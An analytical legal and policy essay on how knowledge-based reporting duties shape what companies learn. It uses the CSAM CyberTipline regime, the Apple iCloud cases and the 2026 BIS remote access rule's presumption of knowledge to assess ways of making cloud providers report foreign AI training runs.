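*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money both players get. In the basic version, that player could take $6 and leave the other $1, or take $5 and leave the other $5. About 74 percent chose the equal split.

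In another version, the deciding player still got $6 for one choice and $5 for the other, but did not know which choice was better for the other player. A coin toss had decided that in advance, and the player could click a button to see the result for free. About 44 percent never clicked. Among players whose hidden payoffs matched the basic game, only about 38 percent chose the equal split. Many people who would have given up a dollar for a stranger if they had known the other player's payoffs took the extra dollar when they could avoid finding out.

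The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little, but other studies have found the same pattern. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind design that also controlled for other explanations, and confirmed the result. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations on the same kind of experiment, covering 56 treatment effects. About 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when the experimenters told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant.

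Vu and colleagues thought that some people are generous mainly to keep a good opinion of themselves, and that ignorance lets them keep that opinion without being generous. In support of this, they found that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people whom the experimenters told. On average, people who choose to look are more likely to act on what they find.

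If that holds for providers, a voluntary system would receive reports mostly from companies already inclined to report. But a player giving up a dollar differs greatly from a company giving up a $5 million account. The players also decided alone, while a provider's account manager answers to a boss and may have colleagues who ask questions. Those colleagues could make it harder or easier to avoid looking. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, which classifies such experiments, notes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. A sales team that never asks what tenants do may see nothing odd in not asking.

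### A duty to report without a duty to search

The model predicts that companies will not look if only actual knowledge counts. One US law has provided a test of this prediction for years. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, online companies must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services through the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police.

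The duty to report begins when a company becomes aware of the material. US law does not require companies to scan for it, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of what 15 technology firms and two nonprofits disclose about child exploitation. JURIST's *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography* (2026) reports that the duty covers both "electronic communication" and "remote computing" services. It therefore applies to companies that store customers' files as well as those that carry messages.

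The penalties apply to a company that knowingly and willfully fails to report. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* recounts that the REPORT Act of 2024 raised the maximum fines to as much as $1 million for a repeated failure by a very large company. A company that never looks faces no fine under the section, so *b* is zero in the model.

A company that wants to look can do so at low cost. NCMEC gives companies a list of hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints of known images and videos. Software compares the hash of each uploaded file with the list, so no employee has to view every picture. Using the list is voluntary. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies had registered to file reports, but just over 300 filed any that year, and five of them filed more than three quarters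 of the reports.

### What the counts measure

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. Eight companies made 81 percent of the reports. The counts in this table and most of the details about quality come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Problem that NCMEC described |
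|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor quality in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Many reports unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No report gave a location or suspect |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Police could not act on most of the reports they commented on |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Missing account and location details in reports of chats |
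| X.AI | Over 135,000 | Over 90 percent unusable until the company resubmitted them |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4 percent gave any location |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Failed to identify child victims in reports of chats |

In 2023 Apple filed 267 CSAM reports, Google filed 1.47 million and Meta filed more than 30.6 million, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*. Google and other storage companies compared uploaded images with databases of known CSAM, while Apple took a different approach, according to iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud is a 'Safe Haven' for CSAM*. Scanning probably accounts for much of the gap, but the companies' services also differ. Meta's users send pictures to strangers and groups, while people mostly use iCloud to store their own.

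Amazon allows a better comparison because it makes different choices for different services. According to its transparency report for 2025, scanning uploads to Amazon Photos led to reports on 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts that year. The report describes no similar scanning of the files that business customers store with Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, though Amazon lets those customers buy scanning software for their own use. AWS customers appear in its figures only where outside hotlines sent Amazon a notice. Hotlines sent 676 notices in 2025 about all Amazon services, and Amazon confirmed CSAM in 595 of them. An IaaS provider's customers resemble AWS customers much more than they resemble Amazon Photos users.

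Amazon's largest figure came from another choice, to scan billions of items from the public web before training its own AI models on them. It reported 1,098,047 items, while its report for 2024 had put detections from its training data and hosted models at 30,744. The 36-fold rise is almost no evidence of how much CSAM existed. People at Amazon reviewed the items in 2026 and confirmed only 4,376. The other 99.6 percent were false matches, and Amazon withdrew them.

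Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the number misled people. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. It also ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form without adding that the images came from training data. For six months, newspapers and a Senate press release treated the reports as evidence of a flood of AI-made images, although none of Amazon's reports concerned such images. In May 2026, NCMEC's published count of AI-related reports for 2025 was 1.5 million. NCMEC later cut that count to a little over 400,000 but left the overall total at 21.3 million, which therefore seems to include about 1.1 million reports that Amazon has withdrawn.

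Report counts also fall when a company changes what it can see or how it files. Meta's count fell from over 30.6 million in 2023 to nearly 11 million in 2025. According to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, NCMEC linked the worldwide decline in 2024 partly to Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages. The other cause was "bundling", which combines related reports into one, so part of the decline involved no loss of information.

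A company can look for violations and still learn too little to make a useful report. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that its systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. For pictures gathered from the public web, there was no customer to identify, but Amazon could have supplied the web addresses and has since begun to do so. A cloud provider would be doing the equivalent if its software flagged a training run but kept no record of the tenant or the number of chips.

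Still, the law does bring in much of what companies already know. The REPORT Act extended the reporting duty to online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, without requiring anyone to search for either. Reports of enticement rose 158 percent from 2024 to 2025, and reports of trafficking rose 323 percent. NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the Act, though the crimes themselves may also have become more common. Many companies had evidently been learning of such cases without reporting them. A rule requiring providers to report the AI training runs they know about might likewise bring in reports of runs that sales staff and engineers have already noticed.

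### Whether Apple was willfully blind

In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a system that would have detected known CSAM in images bound for iCloud. The next year Apple dropped the plan and made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud data, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*. Two women whose childhood abuse appears in circulating images sued the company on behalf of 2,680 people, claiming up to $32.8 billion.

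Judge Noel Wise, of the federal trial court in San Jose, dismissed the case on 13 July 2026. She held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, protected Apple even if it knew in general that people used iCloud for CSAM. She also wrote that no law requires companies to use available technology to find CSAM, and asked Congress to change that. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) notes that Apple therefore broke no duty to report material it had never identified.

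West Virginia has also sued Apple under consumer protection law, calling the failure to scan "a choice". The state's best evidence for this is an internal message in which an Apple employee named Friedman wrote that the company had "chosen to not know" in many places. The case will stay in state court, according to *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026).

The message makes it hard to describe Apple's ignorance as an accident, but it doesn't establish the kind of willful blindness that matters for a duty to report. Like the managers of the provider with 400 tenants, Apple's staff could be sure that some iCloud accounts held CSAM without suspecting any particular account. The case would be different if a hotline had named an account and Apple had refused to check it.

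The low count can't prove the missing belief, because a company that wanted to keep its customers' files private could have the same count as one that wanted not to know. Apple told the court that it had chosen other methods to avoid risks to users' security and privacy. Technology & Marketing Law Blog argues that the judge gave encryption too little weight and that a system for scanning private files would be a new danger, because governments could use it against their own citizens. A court that treated the refusal to scan as knowledge would also create the duty to search that Congress left out.

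For the same reason, a low number of AI training reports would prove little about a cloud provider. The provider might have few foreign tenants, sell only small clusters, or not check for training it would have to report.

### Why firms scan anyway

Many companies scan for CSAM, mostly for reasons that the model leaves out. If penalties were the only motive, the model would predict that no company scans.

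The largest difference is probably that companies don't want users who store CSAM. In the model, a provider that finds a reportable run loses $5 million. A photo service that finds an abuser loses only a small account it doesn't want, so *R* is close to zero or negative. Free hash lists keep *c* low as well. Even a modest wish to keep CSAM off the service is then enough to make looking worthwhile.

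Some companies scan to protect their own products. Amazon checks its training data so that its models are less likely to produce images of child abuse. It has signed voluntary industry principles on AI and child abuse.

Publicity and politics add pressure on providers. NCMEC publishes each company's report count, and West Virginia used Apple's count of 267 against the company. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into the eight companies in the table. In June he published their improvement plans, which the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* summarizes. The committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) reports that by August NCMEC had told him all eight had taken "substantive measures". Grindr, for example, had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data and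 promised to do the same for about 54,000 more. This account comes from Grassley's own committee, but it quotes NCMEC, and the changes are specific enough to check.

No new law required these changes. But all eight companies were already filing reports in large numbers, and Apple was not among them. Pfefferkorn also points out that the misread statistics made Amazon's AI products seem unusually prone to producing abuse images, when Amazon was checking its training data. A company that searches for such images can therefore attract criticism that a company with nothing to report avoids.

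Few of these motives would carry over to AI training. A foreign laboratory that rents 25,000 chips is one of the best customers a provider could have. A provider that missed a training run would also face less public anger than one that missed child abuse. Providers do have reasons to monitor how customers use their machines, such as catching people who pay with stolen cards or hijack accounts to mine cryptocurrency. This monitoring might reveal a training run to a provider that wasn't looking for one.

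## Presumed knowledge in the 2026 remote access rule

Most providers want to keep a foreign laboratory that rents thousands of chips as a customer, so few are likely to check on it voluntarily. In 2025, US export officials began to use presumptions to make firms check. A presumption of knowledge treats a firm as knowing a fact unless the firm shows otherwise. If nobody can find out who is using a data center, the firm, rather than the government, bears the consequences. BIS wrote such a presumption into its remote access rule of November 2026.

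### Red flags and presumptions in 2025

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Training on rented chips produces new weights, and a foreign tenant will normally want to copy them home, so a provider that helps with the training may also be helping with an export. The rule also added red-flag guidance on model weights, according to Mondaq. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025), it created a presumption that certain cloud services would result in an unauthorized export of weights. A US provider would therefore have had a warning sign as soon as a Chinese laboratory asked it to host such a training run, even if nothing else about the order was odd. Companies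 did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS used a different presumption for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. It appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), published a day after the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry can measure a chip but largely depends on its customer to learn what the chip is for. BIS therefore presumed that certain advanced chips were data center processors needing a license. An April 2026 notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) summarizes the three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve a BIS-approved chip designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or a designer that meets criteria written into the rule.

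The foundry presumption depends on the chip, not on what the foundry believes. A foundry that honestly believes a design is for a phone must still use one of the three routes or apply for a license. But because the list is fixed, the foundry knows in advance what proof BIS will accept.

On 13 May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement that made training AI models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country a red flag. As Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'-Based Enforcement* (2025) explains, the statement relied on existing provisions that require a license when an exporter knows that an item will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in those countries. BIS wrote that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential" to enable such uses, which is much weaker than a high probability. A seller that knew only that a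 Chinese company would train models on its chips had reason to ask questions, but did not yet have knowledge of a prohibited use. BIS also warned foreign companies that it could put them on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule, in which case their state of mind would not matter.

Another document concerned Chinese-made AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend series. BIS wrote that there was "a high probability" that making these chips had required a US license, a phrase from its own definition of knowledge. A data center operator that read this and knew it was running Huawei chips could hardly deny being aware of that probability. To keep using them safely, it would need its supplier to confirm that BIS had authorized them. Mondaq calls this the first presumption warning of its kind.

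The May 2025 documents also changed who had to investigate. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, cloud providers would have done some of the checking, but the new guidance told chip sellers to examine their cloud customers when red flags appeared, as National Law Review noted. The Trump administration has since applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's KYC requirements country by country or case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). For example, the January 2026 license policy for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

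### What section 744.24 requires

The 2026 remote access rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. A firm needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that gives covered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran and 19 others). BIS will consider applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions apply.

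The data center can be in any foreign country, including a US ally. WilmerHale notes that a US company operating one abroad gets no exemption. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explained in the preamble that computing power counts as being "for" a Chinese company if another firm rents it and then trains models for that company or supplies models to it. A seller may therefore need to know about the customers of its customer's tenants.

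The requirement continues after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that if a data center later starts providing this much computing power to covered companies, its owner or operator must get a license. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. A seller that ships covered chips without a license must tell the recipient about the license requirement and about its duty to follow BIS's customer-checking guidance, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review (2026). An operator that has received this notice could not easily claim that it had never heard of the rule.

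Data centers that served covered companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. An operator that has applied but received no answer by then does not appear to be protected. BIS wrote that operators without a license would "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define the "significant" computing power that triggers this duty, although it probably means the same threshold, and did not say which prohibition the license would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

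### Counting to 12 million

BIS set the threshold at more than 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can give covered companies access to at most 757 H100s without crossing the threshold of 12,000,000.

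BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital. The table applies this to several cases, including the planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, assuming its 36,000 chips are Nvidia B200s with a TPP of 36,000 each.

| Access given to covered companies | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
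|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s at one site | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 H100s at one site | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two unlinked sites | 6,332,800 per site | No |
| 36,000 B200s at one site | 1,296,000,000 | Yes, 108 times over |

An operator could avoid the threshold, as in the example of the two unlinked sites, by keeping its sites technically separate and placing some Chinese tenants at each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves covered companies, and suggests commenting to BIS on how it adds sites together. The operator would lose efficiency by not pooling its machines, and a tenant could not easily train one large model across both sites.

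It is less clear whether BIS combines different tenants' access. Most law firms describe access for covered "companies", which suggests that ten Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. In the preamble, however, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity".

The threshold is low by the standards of AI training. It would take 758 H100s more than four years at full speed, or about twelve years at 35 percent utilization, to reach the old Executive Order 14110 threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the remote access rule's threshold, according to the National Law Review (2026).

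The threshold is much easier to apply than the 2024 proposal's test because TPP measures capacity, not the work done. A seller or operator can compare a contract with it on the day of signing. BIS wanted to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, so the seller or operator doesn't have to tell training from other uses and mostly doesn't need the signals and classifiers that can reveal a training run. The main exception concerns "commercial recommender systems", which only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shopping site's recommendations. No license is necessary if a data center provides computing to covered companies only for these systems, but the arrangement must be reported to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, so a data center that wants the exclusion has to find out what its tenant is running.

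### Note 3, phrase by phrase

Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) explains how a seller can show that it lacks "knowledge". The general guidance lets an exporter rely on what a customer says until a red flag appears, but for data centers, BIS expects the seller to collect information from the start.

The seller "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide" certain information, so it has to keep the information in a form it can give to officials. A reassuring phone call with no record would not meet this requirement. The information must also be "sufficient", but BIS did not specify how much is enough.

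The seller must obtain information about the data center's own "know your customer" checks, but it does not have to investigate each tenant itself. For example, a company that sells servers to a data center in Norway needs to see whom the Norwegian operator checked and what it found.

The checks must show whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control "any data center customers." "Any" has no minimum, so on its face it covers a tenant with one chip. "Control" also goes beyond the test for needing a license, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. A Singapore company that a Chinese investor controls through a minority stake might appear in the checks even though its headquarters and parent are in Singapore.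 BIS seems to have set no ownership percentage, whereas US banks use 25 percent.

Note 3 also covers data centers "declining or being unable to provide information sufficient to verify compliance". An operator might decline by refusing to discuss its tenants. It might be unable to provide the information because it sells through a reseller and has never learned who the reseller's customers are, or because local privacy law or a confidentiality clause prevents it from sharing what it knows. These cases differ in blame, and a refusal is better evidence than an inability that something is wrong, but refusal and inability have the same legal effect on the seller.

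The rule treats operators that cannot provide ownership records the same as those that refuse to. This addresses a gap in BIS's definition of knowledge, which leaves open how to treat a provider that arranges its business so that it learns nothing about its customers. If only refusal counted, operators could avoid the rule by not collecting the records, and sellers could accept their honest statements that they didn't know. However, operators with ordinary reasons for not knowing may lose access to chips even if they have no Chinese tenants.

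Either failure "shall be considered a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". Under the general guidance, officials would still have to show that the seller was aware of a high probability. Under Note 3, they have to show that the seller went ahead after the data center failed to answer. The seller must then explain why it did not have knowledge.

The presumption applies "unless you are able to resolve that red flag before proceeding". The words "before proceeding" seem to rule out a defense based on evidence gathered afterwards. For example, a seller that ships chips in March and proves in June that every tenant was Norwegian did not resolve the red flag in time. The seller could argue that it cannot have known something untrue. But the definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so officials could reply that the seller needed a license when it shipped,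 whoever the tenants turned out to be. It is uncertain how a court would decide.

### What could rebut the presumption

Suppose the Norwegian data center orders 2,000 H100s. It will rent 1,300 directly to tenants, and its complete ownership records for those tenants show no link to a listed country. It will rent the other 700 to a reseller that won't name its customers. Because the data center can't supply the missing information, the seller is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the flag.

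The seller could resolve it by arithmetic, since the reseller's 700 chips have an aggregate TPP of 11,082,400, which is under the threshold even if all its customers are Chinese. The operator would also need to show that these chips are not linked to others serving covered companies. If the reseller took 1,000 chips, their 15,832,000 TPP would exceed the threshold, and the seller would need other evidence. The reseller might show its customer records to an independent auditor, or sign a contract that caps covered companies' use, with technical limits that enforce the cap. A contract with no means of checking it would probably be weaker. Sincere trust in the operator should not be enough, because the presumption exists for cases where the seller has no other evidence.

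BIS does not appear to have listed the kinds of proof it will accept from sellers, as it did with the three routes in the foundry rule. That leaves room for unusual cases, but a seller cannot be sure its evidence is good enough until officials examine it. The seller could apply for a license to get an answer beforehand.

Read narrowly, the note does not extend the presumption to a seller that never asks. The presumption applies when a data center declines or is unable to answer, and a data center that received no question has done neither. That reading would treat a seller that ignored the note more leniently than one that asked and got no answer. BIS could respond that the seller has not collected the information it was "expected to obtain", and that its failure to ask was a "willful avoidance of facts" under the ordinary definition. BIS would probably have the better argument, since the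 seller had clear notice of what to ask, but it would have to prove awareness without the presumption.

The presumption also does little about convincing lies. A data center that supplies complete but false records has neither refused nor been unable to provide records, and the seller can probably rely on them unless something looks wrong. An intermediary can also hide who is really using the data center. If Tencent did not own or control the third party through which it reportedly dealt with Datasection, an ownership check on Datasection's customer would not have revealed Tencent. The seller would have had to ask whom the customer was working for.

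Sellers have strong reasons to ask data center operators about their customers, because a presumption of knowledge makes not looking much riskier. They can also put pressure on data centers that US officials would find hard to reach. An operator in Norway may not fear a US fine, but it cannot expand without chips, and its supplier now needs its customer records. This pressure is strongest when the operator is buying. Once it has all the chips it wants, it may never face the supplier's questions again.

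### A license requirement, not a report

The 2026 rule does not require US cloud companies to report their customers' AI training. A seller with knowledge of a prohibited use must apply for a license or cancel the sale, and an operator must get a license or stop providing the service. BIS will learn about some tenants from the license applications, but not about tenants whose providers turned them away.

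Section 744.24 does not cover machines inside the United States. National Law Review explains that the section covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and that the EAR defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Note 3 likewise refers to the "foreign data center". If a Chinese laboratory rented 25,000 H100s in Virginia, it would have 33 times the threshold, and section 744.24 would require neither a license nor a report.

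| | The 2024 proposal | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | US cloud providers, which had to make foreign resellers report to them | Sellers of chips and servers, and foreign data center operators |
| Users of concern | Any foreign person | Companies from Macau and 22 embargoed countries |
| Uses of concern | Training certain large models | Any use except qualifying recommender systems |
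| Size threshold | To follow in a later document | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
| What the firm had to do | File a report | Get a license first |
| Chips in US data centers | Covered | Not covered |
| If the facts are unavailable | No knowledge, so no report | Presumed knowledge, unless the seller resolves the flag |

The rule does contain a license requirement and a reporting duty that apply even if the seller does not know what the data center does. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. No license is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the seller must then report the shipments each month, including the quantities, the chips' TPP, the parties and their ultimate parents.

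### Whether BIS had the power

Several law firms doubt that BIS had authority for all of this. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, and repeated that advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreign users could run on a US server but not download. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows the earlier position without completely reversing it.

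The doubts are weakest for a seller's duties. A company that ships a server to Norway is exporting a physical object, and export rules have long depended on what an exporter knows about an object's later use. The presumption in Note 3 mainly supports these duties. BIS's legal position is less certain for an operator whose chips never move. BIS reasons that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a "transfer (in-country)". That argument is easier to accept for a machine tool that goes from making cars to making missiles than for a cloud server, whose ordinary purpose is to serve one tenant after another. Requiring a license each time a tenant would put the server to a prohibited use comes close to regulating the cloud service itself.

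Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale observes that BIS's earlier support for the bill suggested the agency thought it needed new authority. This point has some force, but an agency may seek a statute to settle an argument it expects to win anyway.

The bill also shows how hard it is to draft a rule about states of mind. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Lawler (2026) proposed adding it to another measure in June. The amendment defines remote access as access by a foreign person "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". These are the four mental states of the *Model Penal Code*, but here they seem to describe the foreign person's access. People nearly always log in to a rented cluster on purpose, so the other three words would have almost no effect.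 If the drafters meant the provider's state of mind, BIS could have written controls covering merely negligent providers.

The administration was apparently divided as well. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), officials described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

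### The claim about 2023

BIS also asserted in the preamble that some rentals had been illegal for years. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, which dates from October 2023, requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. Most companies took this to mean chips that such an entity would receive. BIS now says the provision "has never been limited" to those chips, and that a chip is also "for" a Chinese company that bought it through others or had remote use of more than half of the data center's computing power.

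Under this reading, a data center can cause a violation even when a tenant's share of its computing power is below the new threshold. If a Chinese tenant uses 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s, its share is 9,499,200 TPP, which is below the section 744.24 threshold. But that share is 60 percent of the site, and BIS's account of the older provision mentions no minimum size. If a Chinese tenant uses 1,200 of a site's 10,000 H100s, it exceeds the new threshold, but the older provision would not apply because the tenant has only 12 percent of the total.

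The best evidence against the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) interpretation is its own *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the document that created the provision. There, BIS worried that China could use cloud rentals to undermine the chip controls and, as National Law Review recounted in 2025, added that it "continues to evaluate" how to respond through regulation. This suggests that BIS did not think it had just prohibited such rentals. BIS could reply that the remark concerned rentals in general, while its interpretation covers only data centers that mainly serve one restricted customer. That reading is possible but hardly obvious. The 2025 policy statement also fits poorly with BIS's interpretation, because it relied on possible weapons and intelligence uses and did not mention that majority use by a Chinese tenant was already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls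 the assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review's 2026 article calls the interpretation retroactive.

A seller's knowledge of the facts is separate from its knowledge of the law. A company that sold chips in 2024 to a data center it knew served mostly Chinese tenants had knowledge of those tenants, even if it believed the sale was lawful. That belief might not protect it from a civil penalty, but it should help much more against a criminal charge of acting willfully, because the company could point to the 2009 advice.

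BIS told companies that had violated the 2023 provision to disclose it voluntarily. A company that disagrees with the interpretation must decide whether to volunteer evidence against itself. Recent penalties give a rough idea of the stakes. The German manufacturer Bosch disclosed about $72 million of unlicensed shipments to Huawei and its affiliates and paid BIS a penalty of half that amount in June 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026). Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments, the legal maximum. The cases differed in other ways, so disclosure explains only part of the gap.

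### Comments and enforcement since November

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and companies must comply with it during the comment period. Comments are due 60 days after publication. The sixtieth day, 18 January 2027, is a federal holiday, and Morrison Foerster gives the deadline as 19 January. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle sellers and operators to the customer information they now need, so some will have to renegotiate before they can satisfy Note 3.

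By 5 December 2026, when the rule was 16 days old, BIS's news page listed no penalty under it. Officials had also given industry fewer chances to ask what the rule's vaguer terms meant. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, published ten days before the rule took effect, described the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with companies. A seller deciding whether a data center's records are "sufficient" may therefore have to guess, or apply for a license and wait. BIS may have its first occasion to act in February, when the 90-day period for existing services ends.

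## Other ways to write the trigger

The 2026 remote access rule keeps knowledge as its trigger and puts the burden of missing facts on the seller. A drafter who wants reports on AI training could remove knowledge from the trigger, or keep it and set out what a provider must do before it can claim ignorance. Trade groups suggested both kinds of design to the Commerce Department in April 2024. California's legislature passed one design that year, and the European Union (EU) applies another to companies that develop AI models.

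### A fixed amount of computing

BSA, the software trade group, asked Commerce to require reports only when a foreign customer gains access to a very large, defined amount of computing, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110. A provider could then tell from its own billing records whether it had to report, without judging whether a model might help a hacker.

A provider that asks its tenants nothing would have to file the same reports as one that questions them closely, and officials could prove a missed report from invoices alone.

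BSA admitted that a threshold "is not a perfect solution". It thought the threshold would cover too much, because providers cannot tell why a customer needs so much computing, and too little, because it would leave out powerful smaller models. Both concessions are fair, although providers can now tell more about a workload than BSA allowed. If a foreign company spent 132 days answering its users' questions with a finished model on 25,000 H100s, its provider would have to report it, just as it would report a laboratory training a new model on the same chips. Another company could download a capable model for free and train it further on hacking techniques with a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, and nobody would file a report.

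A drafter also has to decide whether to count the most operations the chips could perform or a realistic estimate of what they do perform. A tenant with 25,000 H100s would cross 10²⁶ operations on day 47 if the rule counts the maximum, and on day 132 if it assumes 35 percent utilization. Counting the maximum gives officials earlier notice and leaves less to argue about, but it produces more reports on tenants that never come near the threshold. The rule must also add successive contracts together, or the tenant could stay under the threshold by signing a new 40-day contract each time the old one ended.

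Any numerical threshold also becomes outdated. BSA complained that Order 14110 told Commerce to revise its technical conditions as necessary, which left providers without a predictable benchmark. But a threshold that nobody revises would miss a growing number of capable models as developers learn to train them with less computing power.

### Making the customer report

BSA preferred to put the duty on the customer. A foreign customer that gained access to that much computing would notify the US government, reporting only the amount of computing. The provider would only check that the customer had filed the notice.

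BSA's main reason was the Stored Communications Act, which it thought barred providers from volunteering the proposed report. It argued that the names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses in the report closely match the subscriber records the Act protects. Congress wrote an exception into the Act for reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but none for AI training, and Commerce cannot add one by regulation. BSA thought none of the existing exceptions fitted. However, the Act allows disclosure with consent, so a rule could perhaps require providers to make consent a condition of renting a large cluster.

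The best argument for requiring customers to report is that they know how large a model they plan to train, when training will start and whether anyone has stolen their earlier models. A laboratory can now stay silent because nobody asks, but under this duty its silence would be illegal.

Some laboratories would lie, and the effect would depend on what they had to state. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted customers to certify whether their models met the government's technical conditions, and wanted providers to be able to rely on the certificate. If a laboratory falsely certified that it was not training such a model, the government would receive no report, and the certificate would protect the provider from blame. The Coalition suggested no exception for a provider that knows the certificate is false, although its similar proposal on customers' identities included one for providers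 with specific reasons to disbelieve a statement. Without an exception, an account manager who was almost certain that a customer was training a reportable model could accept the certificate and do nothing, but adding one would again require officials to prove what the manager believed.

BSA's version is harder to evade because the duty depends on access to computing, regardless of how the customer uses it. A tenant with 25,000 chips that claimed to be rendering animation would still owe a notice, and the provider's invoices would show its access. The tenant could still pose as an American company or divide the work among several providers. BSA also did not say what a provider should do when a customer has not filed. The government would learn nothing if the provider only had to refuse service, and requiring the provider to tell the government would still make it report on its customer.

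BSA also proposed that developers report their computing to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. That could work among allies, but a Chinese laboratory would report to the Chinese government, which would have little reason to tell the United States.

### When a developer must notify Brussels

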